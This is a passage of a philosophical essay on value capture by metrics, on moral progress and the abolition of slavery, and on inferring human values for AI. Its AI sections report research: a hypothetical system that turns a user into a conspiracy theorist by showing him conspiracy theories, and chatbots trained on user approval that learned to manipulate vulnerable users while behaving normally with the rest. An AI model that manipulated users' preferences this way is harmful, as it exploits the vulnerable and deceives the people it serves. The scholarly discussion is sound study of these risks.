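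They report that law schools had different missions before the rankings. Some trained scholars or corporate lawyers, and others served local communities with few lawyers. Schools serving these communities might admit students with modest test scores, but after the rankings began, this lowered their position, and applicants and donors soon lost interest. Most schools gave up their distinctive missions and worked on what the magazine's formula counted, such as the test scores of new students and the share of graduates with jobs. Deans moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high scores. Some schools put weaker applicants into part-time courses, which the formula left out at the time, or gave their own graduates temporary jobs.

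Sauder and Espeland argue in *The discipline of rankings* that the rankings worked by coercion as well as seduction. Only the seduction is value capture. A dean who will lose donors if her school falls five places has a reason to chase the ranking whatever she values. When Yale and Harvard stopped giving the magazine data in 2022, Yale's dean complained that the rankings discouraged schools from supporting public-interest careers, so she at least still had a standard for criticising them. The students are a better example of value capture. Some cared about rank because employers did, but most seemed to care about it directly and to assume they should go to the highest-ranked school that would take them.

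The evidence that the rankings changed what schools did is stronger than the evidence that they changed what students wanted. Nobody recorded the same students' values before and after they saw the list, and people who discuss admissions online may worry about rank more than most. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry found that governments became very keen to rise in the UN's Human Development Index, although no money or other concrete benefit depended on their rank and the index's own committee had called it a gross oversimplification.

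### When the target moves to meet the proxy

Let U be John's step count and V be how good the holiday is for him. Before he owned a Fitbit, he wanted dinners and operas, and U would have been a poor proxy for V. Now he wants steps. If the holiday is good for him to the extent that it gives him what he currently wants, V has become U, and the proxy cannot fail. Unlike John, the school district could still object, because it went on wanting its pupils to learn mathematics after coaching had made the test a poor measure of that.

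Application capture is easier for a subjectivist to criticise than wholesale capture. The academic who counts citations still says he wants understanding, so his metric fails by a standard he accepts today. To criticise wholesale capture, the subjectivist needs a standard other than what the person wants now.

She might judge by what the person wanted earlier. By that standard, John's holiday went badly, because it wasn't what he wanted before the Fitbit. But the standard would also make Nguyen's rock climbing a waste of time. For his first twenty years he avoided exercise, which he thought of as burning calories on a treadmill, and then he discovered climbing and loved it. Every such discovery would be a loss by this standard, however glad of it the person is later.

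Later wants give the right answer about the climbing, but they let any successful manipulation justify itself. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a system that can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would hate this now, but after the first dose he would want more. Each dose scores −100 by his original wants and +100 by his new ones. Suppose that leaving him alone scores zero, and that the system shows him conspiracy theories five times:

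| Wants used as the standard | Total |
|---|---|
| Those Bob had at the start | −500 |
| Those he has at each moment | +300 |
| Those he has at the end | +500 |

Under two of the three standards, we should turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests that a person making a decision should give some weight to her past, present and future selves. That seems fairer, but the answer depends on the weights, as it did with GDP.

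Idealised wants, such as those of the fully informed adviser discussed earlier, don't clearly help either. Suppose a student once hoped to work in a legal clinic for tenants, but now wants only to attend the highest-ranked school that will admit her. She already knows that the magazine's ranking formula ignores clinics. Learning more may not change what she wants, in which case nothing has gone wrong by this standard. Her younger self might have chosen the clinic given the same facts, so we would have to decide which self's informed wants to use as the standard.

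One way to judge such a change is by how it came about. The philosopher John Christman argues, roughly, that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. Many people buy Fitbits because they expect the score to change what motivates them, and they approve of the process from start to finish. If John was one of them, his change meets Christman's standard. Some changes that turn out well also fail it. A woman might move to a village for her husband's job, resent it for the first year, and slowly come to love the place. She resisted the change, but it would be odd to count that against the life she now enjoys.

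An objective list avoids these questions about whose wants to use. If friendship and art are good for John whatever he wants, the Fitbit led him away from what was good for him. But when Nguyen started climbing, trying to move up the scale climbers use to rate difficulty made him miserable. He began to look for elegant climbs instead, and to do them as delicately as he could. If the list includes athletic achievement but not enjoyment, he made his life worse by switching. A list with both might give the right answer, but only if enjoyment has enough weight.

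### The same numbers, a different story

Carroll and colleagues give a formal model of this problem in which each state of mind θ has its own reward function, so changing a person's mind also changes how he scores what happens. Sometimes one course of action is best by every reward function the person could come to have. When no course of action meets this condition, as in Bob's case, they call the situation normatively ambiguous.

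They compare eight standards for such situations. One uses what a person would have wanted if the system had left him alone, which rules out helping him to improve on those wants. All eight either permit influence that most people would find objectionable or are too cautious to be practical. The most cautious allows the system to act only if the person, in every state of mind he could reach, would like the result at least as much as the system doing nothing. This resembles the judgment against the shell factories, which held under every weighting. But Bob's preferences in his two states of mind are so opposed that the system isn't allowed to act at all.

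Carroll and colleagues also notice that the same scores could fit a change most of us would approve of, such as the system getting Bob to practise the piano, which he hates at first and then loves. So we can't tell from the pattern of someone's wants over time whether a change was growth or capture. We also need to know what the person came to want, or how the system brought them to want it. A subjectivist will prefer the second kind of information, which helps with Bob if the conspiracy theories were lies. It helps less with John, because the Fitbit counted his steps correctly.

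In 2024, Marcus Williams, Carroll and others trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The training went well as measured by approval, but the chatbots learned to manipulate the vulnerable users while behaving normally with the rest, even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable.

### Sour grapes and music lessons

People's wants can also shrink to fit what is available. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If we judge by what the fox wants now, he has lost nothing. Elster calls such preferences adaptive and criticizes how they form. The fox's want changes without his noticing, to spare him frustration, which is different from deliberately learning to like what one can have.

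Elster also distinguishes adaptation from learning. Someone who moves to the city, comes to prefer it, and still prefers it after moving back to the country has probably learned something. If her preference changes with every move, she has only adapted. John would seem to have only adapted if he forgot about steps a week after losing his Fitbit. But the test isn't reliable, since an addict's craving may last for years after he quits, and we wouldn't call that learning.

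Martha Nussbaum (2000) describes women in a poor part of southern India who were badly malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently did not consider their conditions unhealthy until they learned otherwise through a government programme. Nussbaum concludes that we can't judge how people are doing by whether they are satisfied, and proposes a list of things everyone should be able to have and do, including bodily health. A subjectivist can reply that these women lacked information. The subjectivist has more trouble with a woman who knows that she is underfed and believes that a wife deserves no better.

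Donald Bruckner (2009) thinks that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that the ones worth acting on are those the person endorses. A dancer who injures her knee might come to prefer teaching, and it would be cruel to tell her that this preference doesn't count because she formed it when she had no choice. Bruckner's view seems right about her but wrong about the underfed wife, if she wholeheartedly endorses her place in the family. We could combine his view with Nussbaum's by using her list as a minimum and endorsement as the test for everything above it. But that doesn't settle the case of John, who is well fed, healthy and free to go to the opera.

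In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who try to acquire a value they can't yet fully appreciate. A student takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music, which bores her. She can't yet say what is so good about it. To keep herself listening, she promises herself chocolate or thinks about her grade. Callard calls reasons like hers proleptic. The student acts on a reason she can grasp now, knowing it stands in for a better one she hopes to grasp later.

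A metric can therefore help someone acquire a value as well as replace one. Halfway through the term, this student may be hard to tell apart from a classmate who cares only about the grade, since both revise for the same exam. But if the teacher starts giving top marks for memorising composers' dates, the aspiring music lover, unlike her classmate, has a reason to complain that the grade no longer helps her, even though she still can't say what she is listening for. So a person can notice that a metric is leading her away from her target before she can state what the target is. The thermometer makers were in a similar position before anyone had defined temperature.

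As Nguyen notes, Callard requires the process to begin with a desire to become the kind of person who has the value. This requirement distinguishes the student from John, assuming John never set out to prefer steps to opera. But it can't always distinguish growth from capture. A man who goes to concerts only to please his wife may come to love them, and an ambitious student may sincerely want to become someone who cares only about rank.

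### What Nguyen thinks people lose

Nguyen has changed his view of why value capture is harmful. In a talk also called *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2021) said that people who internalise metrics damage their autonomy. He now sets that argument aside, without ruling out a better version of it, because people often choose capture freely and everyone gets many of their values from other people. He now objects that the values fit people badly. Following the philosopher Elijah Millgram, he thinks that we try out particular goals and learn from our boredom or interest whether they suit us. Some climbers thrive on the difficulty scale that made him miserable. A person who adopts an institution's metric unchanged never adjusts it to suit herself, and its designers could not have done so for her. Nguyen accepts that this drawback is sometimes worth tolerating, for instance when millions of people have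 to cooperate on vaccination.

This argument needs a standard other than what the captured person now wants, but that standard doesn't have to be objective. Nguyen first says that people with well-fitted values flourish. For readers who find "flourish" mysterious, he says instead that these people's lives are emotionally better, with more interest and less boredom. A subjectivist could accept the second version, since interest and boredom are a person's own responses. This version also explains Nguyen's own career well. He loved philosophy before he cared about the rankings and was bored while he followed them, so both his earlier wants and his feelings at the time were reasons not to follow them.

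The second version is less convincing about people who enjoy being captured. Nguyen says that a clear score is pleasant because it spares us the confusion of ordinary values, and that a captured person can be wholehearted and energetic. If John enjoys reaching 15,000 steps more than he ever enjoyed an opera, his feelings suggest that the goal suits him. Nguyen could answer that John might enjoy something else even more, and John could test this by going without the Fitbit for a month. If he went to the opera and to dinner every week and missed his steps the whole time, his feelings would not support the claim that he had lost something, though Nguyen's relative could still complain that he had ruined her holiday. To defend the claim, we would have to appeal to what he used to want, or say that friendship and art are good for him regardless of his feelings.

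## The abolition of slavery: moral improvement with and without a moral truth

People sometimes come to think that something they once accepted without question was terrible. John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships in the early 1750s. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he was deeply religious and had no scruples about the trade. He looked back on it in horror only later in life, after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

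Almost everyone today agrees with the older Newton that a moral code permitting slavery was defective. If it was, it fell short of something. The obvious candidate is a moral truth, namely that slavery is wrong whatever anyone thinks of it. But many people who condemn slavery don't believe in moral truths of that kind, so they have to say what else the old code fell short of.

British opinion changed quickly. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how pamphlets, poems and sermons about the slave trade spread across the country within a few years, while local societies flooded Parliament with petitions and people of every class and religion boycotted slave-grown sugar. A conservative backlash against the French Revolution delayed the movement. British activists and enslaved people resisting across the Atlantic revived it, and Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery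 itself in 1833. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, restored it under Napoleon in 1802, and abolished it again in 1848.

Any account of this improvement has to deal with two hard cases. One is a slaveholder who has all his facts right and whose opinions are consistent. The other is a society that restores slavery, as France did in 1802, and never abolishes it again, so that its later members think of abolition as we think of slavery.

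### Huemer's argument from history

A moral realist can say that the slaveholder is mistaken and that the society has become worse, whatever either of them believes. Huemer (2016) argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that history is also evidence for realism. Over the centuries, societies have moved towards what he calls liberal values, which are the moral equality of persons, respect for the individual, and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion. Aristotle classed the just capture of slaves as a kind of hunting or war, but today slavery is illegal in every country. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, but now about half are. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3.

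Huemer thinks that people who deny moral truth cannot easily explain this moral improvement. Natural selection is much too slow. The United States ended its segregation laws in the 1960s, and nobody thinks this happened because racists had begun to have fewer children. Abolition may have happened because industrial economies had less use for slaves, but that would not explain why women got the vote or why governments gave up torture. It would be a remarkable coincidence if unrelated causes had all pushed in the same moral direction.

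His own explanation is that people can grasp some moral truths by reason, much as they grasp truths of mathematics, although emotion and culture often lead them astray. In each generation a few people see slightly further than the rest and persuade others. John Locke, for example, argued for religious toleration but could not bring himself to extend it to atheists, which left something for later reformers to do. Applied to slavery, the explanation goes like this:

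1. Human moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time.
2. Slavery is seriously unjust.
3. So people would probably come to regard it as seriously unjust.
4. People tend to abolish practices that they generally regard as seriously unjust.
5. So people would probably abolish slavery.

The injustice of slavery makes abolition predictable here without causing anything, just as the truth of a theorem makes it predictable that mathematicians will eventually agree on it.

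The first step is weak because agreement among many societies is good evidence only if they reached their views separately, and they didn't. The British navy spent decades suppressing the slave trade, and campaigners for women's votes learned from the campaign against slavery. The societies' agreement may partly resemble that of the wine judges who trained together. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Brown argues that many civilisations held slaves, but only one lasting movement to abolish slavery began, in eighteenth-century Britain. If abolition had been bound to happen, we would expect several such movements.

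The trend also reversed for a long time. Slavery had mostly disappeared from north-western Europe by the late Middle Ages, but Europeans then shipped some twelve million enslaved Africans across the Atlantic. Huemer can blame greed, and he may be right. But if he counts every step towards liberal values as insight and every step away as bias, his account would fit almost any history. He is more convincing when he argues that natural selection alone can't explain why people turned against slavery.

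### Mackie on relativity and queerness

The philosopher John Mackie, who gave error theory its name in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), drew the opposite lesson from history. His argument from relativity has four steps:

1. Moral codes differ greatly between societies and periods.
2. Either people perceive objective values, most of them badly, or their codes reflect the ways they live.
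3. The second explanation is better. People seem to approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round.
4. So the variety of codes is evidence against objective values.

Huemer replies that people once disagreed just as widely about nature. The ancient Egyptians thought the earth was the child of sky and moisture, and medieval doctors blamed disease on four bodily fluids. Mackie had anticipated this reply. He thought scientists disagree because they are guessing from too little evidence, which doesn't seem to be why people disagree about ethics. Realists have a better answer in the case of slavery. Slaveholders had a lot of money at stake and many false beliefs about the people they enslaved, so they were in a poor position to judge, whether or not there was a moral truth to find. This answer covers most actual slaveholders, though not the consistent one.

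Mackie's other argument is that objective values would be "queer", meaning unlike anything else we know of.

1. If slavery were objectively wrong, that fact would by itself demand that people oppose it, whatever they happened to want.
2. No other fact we know of makes demands like that.
3. To detect such a fact, people would need some special faculty, unlike their ordinary ways of finding things out.
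4. We would also have to explain how the wrongness is connected to the violence and captivity. People say that slavery is wrong because it is cruel, but it is hard to say what in the world that "because" stands for.
5. It is simpler to suppose that there are no such facts and that people project their own attitudes onto the world.

Some realists reject the first step. On a view like Boyd's, wrongness might be a natural property, such as a tendency to destroy what people need. A planter could know that slavery has this property and be unmoved. This removes the mystery, but the consistent slaveholder can now agree that slavery is wrong and ask why he should stop.

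Other realists accept the first step but point to equally odd things that we don't want to give up. Huemer notes that numbers don't cause anything either, yet we know facts about them. Reasons for belief are perhaps a closer comparison. A captain who sees water rising in the hold has a reason to believe that his ship is leaking, whether he wants to believe it or not. If demands that don't depend on what we want are too strange to exist, he has no such reason. Mackie's defenders can reply that reasons for belief depend on wanting the truth, but a captain who didn't care about the truth would still seem to have a reason to think his ship was leaking.

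### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Sharon Street, who defends the man indifferent to future Tuesdays, has an argument against realism that doesn't depend on whether objective values would be strange. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she asks how realists can explain where our values came from.

1. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Almost everywhere, people think that they have reason to survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Creatures with the opposite values would have left few descendants.
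2. A realist must say whether this influence had anything to do with the independent truth about value.
3. Suppose it had nothing to do with it. Then we have been trying to reach Bermuda by letting the wind and tides carry the boat, and most of our values are probably wrong.
4. Suppose instead that selection favoured our ancestors because they could grasp the truth about value. This is poor science, since a simpler explanation is available. Parents who felt that they should feed their children left more descendants because they fed them, and it made no difference whether the feeling was correct.
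5. So realists have to accept either that we are hopelessly wrong or a bad explanation of why we are right.

Street adds that the second option doesn't explain tendencies we now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of our own group. The simpler explanation does, because people who favoured their own group were mostly helping relatives and others likely to help them in return.

Huemer would say that selection explains the old prejudice and that reason explains its correction. Street replies that when people reflect on their values, they can only test some against others, and all of them have the same evolutionary history. She compares this to cleaning contaminated material with contaminated tools. We also check our eyesight by looking again, but we can explain well why selection favoured accurate sight. Ancestors who misjudged where a predator was got eaten, whereas misjudging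 the rights of strangers had no comparable consequence for them.

Several realists have tried to answer the evolutionary challenge. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts all fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, considers the claim that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If the claim is true, then selection, by making us enjoy some things and suffer from others, gave us many true opinions by luck, without tracking the truth. If it is false, we are badly wrong about value, and a realist should admit it. Either way, evolution gives realists nothing new to worry about. But we would still like to know which case we are in, and we have only our evolved opinions to judge by.

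A third reply is that the argument proves too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes the common response that if the argument refutes objective reasons for action, it also refutes objective reasons for belief, which few philosophers are willing to give up.

Even if none of these replies works, there may still be moral truths. Shafer-Landau, in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, accordingly treats such arguments as a threat to our knowledge of morality. But a moral truth that nobody could know would be little help in judging the old code, because we couldn't tell whether slavery or abolition fell short of it.

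### Progress from a problem

The philosopher Philip Kitcher explains moral progress without appealing to an independent moral truth. In *Précis of The Ethical Project*, Kitcher (2012) remarks that most people who have ever lived have thought of their ethical principles as handed down by some authority. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he describes ethics as something people invented and are still working on, like a technology. Early humans needed to live together, but they often ignored what others in the group wanted. This caused constant trouble, so they made rules to deal with it.

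On this view, people make progress when they solve such problems. Kitcher distinguishes progress *to* a destination from progress *from* a difficulty. A doctor who cures an infection has made progress, even if she has no idea what perfect health would be. Sen similarly compares real societies without using an ideal one, and Chang gives a similar account of how people improved the thermometer. Slavery was an enormous failure to respond to what enslaved people wanted, so ending it was progress, whether or not it brought anyone nearer to a perfect moral code.

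We still need to know whose problem counts. Slavery solved a problem for planters, who needed people to cut sugar cane. A society that restored slavery and kept enough soldiers might have very little open conflict. Kitcher can answer that this society would still be ignoring what the enslaved people wanted, and that ethics began as a remedy for that. But an original function doesn't always bind us, as with sweetness and diet drinks. A consistent slaveholder can say he has no interest in continuing the project Kitcher describes.

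Rottschaefer (2012), in *The Moral Realism of Pragmatic Naturalism*, accepts much of Kitcher's account but thinks only moral realism can explain why the solutions succeed. Abolition helped because slavery was bad for the people who suffered it, and the planters' approval couldn't change this. But a subjectivist can agree, because those people hated being enslaved.

### Contention and experiment

Kitcher's account doesn't explain how people who are comfortable with a practice find out that it is a problem. Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher who has studied the British abolition of slavery, thinks power is the main obstacle. People who can give orders without answering for them easily mistake what suits them for what is right. Argument alone seldom corrects this. Slaveholders, for instance, accepted the Golden Rule and said that if they were slaves they would want a kind master. Petitions, boycotts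 and revolts made the question harder to avoid. In the Jamaican revolt of the winter of 1831–32, tens of thousands of enslaved people demanded freedom and wages.

People can then try a different arrangement. Like the pragmatists, Anderson (2014) holds in *The Quest for Free Labor* that we can test moral principles by living according to them. Every society that ended slavery had to experiment with free labour, and she asks what people thought these experiments were testing.

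Defenders of slavery had predicted that freed people in Jamaica would not work without the whip. After emancipation the island's sugar output fell by about half, and the planters took this as proof. But many freed people were still working, having left the estates to farm their own plots. Sugar output was a poor proxy for whether they worked, and a worse one for whether they were free. Anderson argues that freed people's struggles over the terms of their labour shaped how others understood freedom. She thinks people are more likely to correct a systematic bias when everyone affected can help design and interpret the experiment.

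Anderson's approach gives us good reason to distrust the slaveholder's consistency, since he prevents the people best placed to contradict him from doing so. It also helps with societies that return to slavery, because a return imposed by force isn't learning from experience. In 1802 Napoleon sent an army to the Caribbean, and his troops restored slavery in Guadeloupe by killing thousands of people who resisted.

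This has two limits. Large popular movements have also spread hatred, so a change doesn't count as a correction just because people fought for it. And the requirement that everyone affected should have a say comes close to the moral equality that the slaveholder denies. That requirement is sound advice for anyone who wants to know what slavery does to people, but a slaveholder who already knows and doesn't care would learn nothing from the experiment.

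### What follows from values people already hold

Constructivists would look to the slaveholder's other values for evidence of a mistake. In Street's version, a judgement about what a person has reason to do is true if that person would still make it after testing all their judgements against one another and the facts. Philosophers call the result of this testing reflective equilibrium. Street's example is a man who thinks he may treat outsiders worse than his own group. He is wrong if he would give up that opinion after comparing it with the rest of what he believes. So he can make moral mistakes even though his own attitudes set the standard.

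Many real slaveholders were open to this kind of criticism. In an 1852 speech, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery in Maryland, pointed out that Southern states made it a crime to teach slaves to read and punished slaves for dozens of offences. Nobody passes such laws about cattle, so the lawmakers were already treating enslaved people as responsible human beings who could learn.

On other points the slaveholders were more consistent than their critics. Exodus says that an owner who beats a slave should go unpunished if the slave gets up after a day or two. Oshatz (2008), in *The Problem of Moral Progress*, describes American Protestants who opposed slavery but could not make their case from the letter of the Bible, and who had to reconcile two conflicting loyalties. A devout planter's beliefs might have been more consistent than theirs.

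If a slaveholder's values really did survive every such test, Street would have to say that he has made no mistake about his own reasons. We would still have reason to stop him, given our values. In the society that drifts back, the truth about people's reasons would change once their deepest attitudes had changed, as in the case of John and his step count, but with terrible consequences.

Christine Korsgaard, a constructivist who follows Immanuel Kant, denies that a slaveholder could be consistent. She argues that anyone who acts for reasons treats her own choices as worth something, so she must value the capacity to choose. Korsgaard thinks consistency then requires her to value the same capacity in other people. If this argument worked, anyone who valued anything would be committed to condemning slavery, and we would not need moral facts independent of every standpoint. But the step from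 valuing one's own capacity to valuing other people's is doubtful, since a miser can consistently value his own money without caring about anyone else's.

### Blackburn on saying "we were wrong"

Expressivists think that calling slavery wrong expresses disapproval. Simon Blackburn, who has defended expressivism since the 1980s, denies what seems to follow, that slavery would have been fine if everyone had approved. He says that "slavery would be fine if everyone approved" is itself a moral statement, and that it expresses a willingness to let general approval settle the matter. Hardly anyone has that attitude, since a person who hates slavery also hates the thought of a world in which everybody accepts it.

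Blackburn explains other things that realists say in the same way. Someone who says "we were wrong about slavery" rejects an attitude her society used to have and endorses the change, perhaps because people became better informed or more sympathetic. If she says "I may be wrong about prisons", she admits that a similar improvement might change her mind. Blackburn calls this project quasi-realism, which aims to earn the right to talk as realists do without believing in the kind of moral facts they believe in.

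So an expressivist can sincerely say that the consistent slaveholder is wrong and that the society drifting back is getting worse. The slaveholder can say the same about us. A realist will object that, on this view, nothing makes one side right. Blackburn would reply that "Which side is right?" is a moral question, and that he has answered it by condemning slavery. This won't satisfy people who feel that a further question remains, though it is surprisingly hard to say what that question is.

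Peter Geach raised a more technical difficulty in the 1960s. A person can say "if slavery is wrong, then buying slave-grown sugar is wrong" without disapproving of either. Blackburn suggested that she disapproves of condemning slavery while tolerating the purchase of the sugar. But someone who accepts the conditional, condemns slavery and still sees nothing wrong with buying the sugar seems to be making a logical mistake, and on Blackburn's account he only has attitudes that he himself disapproves of. Expressivists have since proposed more elaborate solutions, but none is generally accepted.

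In 2007 Andy Egan found a problem with Blackburn's account of what it means to think "I may be wrong". On that account, I may be wrong if something I would recognise as an improvement could change my mind. Suppose a man's view of slavery would survive every such improvement. We can say that he is mistaken, but he cannot coherently think that he might be. The same is true of our own deepest convictions, so each of us has to think we are immune to a kind of error that everyone else can make.

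### What an error theorist can still say

An error theorist doesn't believe that slavery was morally wrong or that it was morally permissible. She can still detest slavery and campaign against it. She can also say a good deal about standards that fail, because Mackie allowed that there are plain facts about how well something meets a given standard. For example, judges at a sheepdog trial and people who grade apples can be right or wrong by the standards they are applying.

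She can therefore hold people to purposes they have stated. In 1776 the American colonies declared that all men are created equal, while about half a million people there were slaves. Their laws allowing slavery failed by the declaration's standard. But this criticism works only on people who have stated a purpose that their practice violates. In 1861 Alexander Stephens, vice-president of the Confederacy, said that its government rested on the opposite idea, that Black people were not the equals of white people, and slavery was consistent with that idea.

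Mackie himself suggested that the purpose of morality as a whole is to counteract the harm people do because their sympathies are limited. The Confederate code failed badly by that standard. It also failed by the declaration of 1776, and by the standards of the three and a half million people it kept enslaved. Each of these claims describes failure relative to some standard, and an error theorist can accept them all. She can agree with the abolitionists that slavery was torment for the people who lived under it, that its defenders said false things about them, and that Jamaica's planters misread the sugar figures. But she can't say that a planter who knew all this and carried on was violating a standard he morally ought to have followed.

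### What philosophers believe

David Bourget and David Chalmers sent their 2020 PhilPapers survey to 7,685 philosophers, of whom 1,785 replied. About 62 per cent accepted moral realism or leaned towards it, and 26 per cent did the same for anti-realism. The rest gave other answers. In 2009 the figure for realism was 56 per cent, in a survey that covered fewer departments. A smaller group in 2020 also answered a more detailed question:

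| Position | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| Realism, with moral facts as natural facts | 32% |
| Realism, with moral facts as a kind of their own | 27% |
| Constructivism | 21% |
| Expressivism | 11% |
| Error theory | 5% |

These figures show that moral realism is a respectable opinion among people who know the objections to it, though a large minority of them reject it. We can't treat 62 per cent as the probability that moral realism is true, because the respondents' answers aren't independent. Most respondents work in English, and many had the same teachers and read the same books. People who believe in moral facts may also be more likely to take up moral philosophy.

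Respondents to the survey had to decide for themselves what "moral realism" means, so some constructivists may have chosen it and others not. The results also don't show how many respondents condemn slavery. Presumably nearly all of them do, including the 5 per cent who would hesitate to call the condemnation true.

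## Inferring human values: comparing one reading of a person with another

An engineer who wants a machine to help people might have it watch them and work out what they value, which researchers call value learning. *Reducing Goodhart* (2021), Charlie Steiner's series of posts about AI safety, denies that there is a single true target even when the machine only has to find out what one particular person wants, which seems to require much less than a moral truth.

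Steiner objects to an argument he calls Absolute Goodhart, which makes value learning look hopeless. In this argument, any U that the machine learns will differ at least slightly from the person's values, V, so the person will be worse off if the machine pursues U hard enough. He thinks humans have no V, so the argument is wrong to assume one.

Suppose a household robot is watching Ruth, who buys apples, says she wants to lose weight, and eats biscuits late at night from a tin on which she has stuck a note reading "No". Before the robot can infer what she wants, its designers have to decide whether the note is part of Ruth or part of her surroundings, and whether eating the biscuits is a mistake or shows what she really wants. They need a way to settle conflicts between what she wants in the morning and what she wants at night. They also have to extend her wants to situations she has never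 met, such as the offer of a pill that removes hunger for good. Steiner thinks there is no privileged way to make these choices, and that different choices lead to different values. Ruth is a physical system that we can usefully describe as wanting things, and more than one such description will fit her.

### Why behaviour does not separate goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a result that supports part of this. They grant the observer more than any robot could have, which is perfect knowledge of what a person would do in every situation. This is her policy, π. They then divide the explanation of her behaviour into two parts. A reward function R gives the value to her of each action in each situation, and a planner p turns those values into behaviour, with all her biases and lapses.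 A pair of these explains what she does if

p(R) = π.

For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them. It can simply ignore the reward function and produce π regardless. So Ruth's behaviour, by itself, rules out no account of what she wants. Here are five readings of what happens at eleven at night, with numbers chosen for illustration:

| Reading | Value of biscuit | Value of apple | How Ruth chooses |
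|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 5 | Usually takes the better option, but lapses late at night |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Does what she does whatever she values |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Always takes the better option |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Always takes the worse option |
| Reversed | −2 | −5 | Usually takes the worse option, but lapses late at night |

On the greedy reading, Ruth values whatever she is about to do, so when she eats an apple at breakfast, the apple has a value of 1. On the reversed reading, she hates apples even more than biscuits, and the biscuit at eleven is one of the few times she gets the food she hates less. All five readings predict the same behaviour at every hour. Asking Ruth doesn't help by itself, because her answers are also behaviour.

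A robot that picks the wrong reading could do a lot of harm. Suppose its possible plans range from 0 to 10 on R, and it chooses one that scores 6. If R is right, it loses 4 compared with the best plan. If the reverse, −R, is right, the best plan scores 0 and this one scores −6, so it loses 6. The two losses add up to 10 whichever plan it chooses, so at least one is 5 or more. As long as the robot can't rule out either reading, every plan risks at least half of the largest possible loss.

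Scientists often choose between rival explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Running a pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy readings need only the policy and a few more lines of code, so they are about as simple as a reading can be. The reversed reading only adds two minus signs to the ordinary one, so it is about as simple as the ordinary one.

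The ordinary reading is probably longer than the first three, because it has to include the strength of each of Ruth's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reading that treats this effect as a mistake has to include its size in each case. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the ordinary reading is longer, but they don't prove it. Their results also assume a sensible programming language, because somebody could invent one in which the ordinary reading takes a single character.

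Yet people judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which observation alone could not have taught them. One might be that people usually try to get what they want. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest a more detailed one, that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. We could then explain the biscuits as a habit that saves a tired woman from thinking. The reversed Ruth, who goes to great trouble to defeat herself, would be very unlikely. This is a plausible way to choose between the readings, but it is itself a normative assumption, because it assumes that people act sensibly.

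### Competent preferences and how people want others to read them

Steiner's own proposal starts from how people explain each other in ordinary life. He calls a preference competent if assuming a person has it helps predict what she does in many different situations. Someone who chooses two bananas over one, both morning and evening and whatever the wording of the offer, competently prefers two. If her choice depends on the wording, or on which of two articles about bananas she read first, the preference is less competent. Steiner compares competent preferences to the ideal gas law, which is useful within certain limits and isn't meant to explain everything.

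This is enough to identify the familiar kind of failure. Some trainers gave their dolphins a fish for each piece of rubbish they brought out of the pool, and the dolphins learned to hoard rubbish and tear it into smaller pieces. We can predict the trainers much better if we suppose they wanted a clean pool than if we suppose they wanted a pool full of shreds. So we can say the scheme failed without claiming that the trainers had a complete V. The same is true of OpenAI's researchers and their boat.

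Prediction can't be the only test, though. The greedy reading predicts Ruth perfectly, and so would a complete physical description of her, which would make the laws of physics her "values". Steiner therefore considers only models that treat her as an agent with human limitations, and he admits he can't fully define these. To choose among them, he relies on what he calls meta-preferences, which include people's preferences about how others should interpret them. For example, Ruth may want the robot to treat the biscuits as a lapse, or she may find that patronising.

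Meta-preferences also cover how to settle conflicts between preferences. A man who likes both sugar and dancing would not want a machine to conclude that he should stay at home eating sugar for ever. Or suppose a machine repeatedly has to choose between options on which his intuitions are evenly balanced, and each time it picks the one that leads to more paperclips. He might accept each choice but still object to how the machine makes them.

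We should rely on a model of a person only within its domain of validity, just as we rely on Newton's laws for cars but not for anything close to the speed of light. Reasonable models of Ruth will all predict that she would like a cup of tea, but their predictions may differ on whether she would like to have her mind copied into a computer. Steiner suggests that we trust such models where their predictions broadly agree, and trust them less as the predictions diverge.

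Steiner then restates Goodhart's law as what he calls Relative Goodhart, in which we judge one model of a person's values by other reasonable models of the same person. A machine that picks whatever one model rates highest will tend to pick things that this model overrates by the standards of the others, which corresponds to regressional failure. If the machine optimizes harder, it may reach situations where the models no longer agree at all, which corresponds to extremal failure. We can look up the other models' ratings, which was impossible with V. In the last post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, he says that a value-learning machine only has to land somewhere in "the fuzzy blob of values" that others can attribute to us.

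### A meal that one model loves

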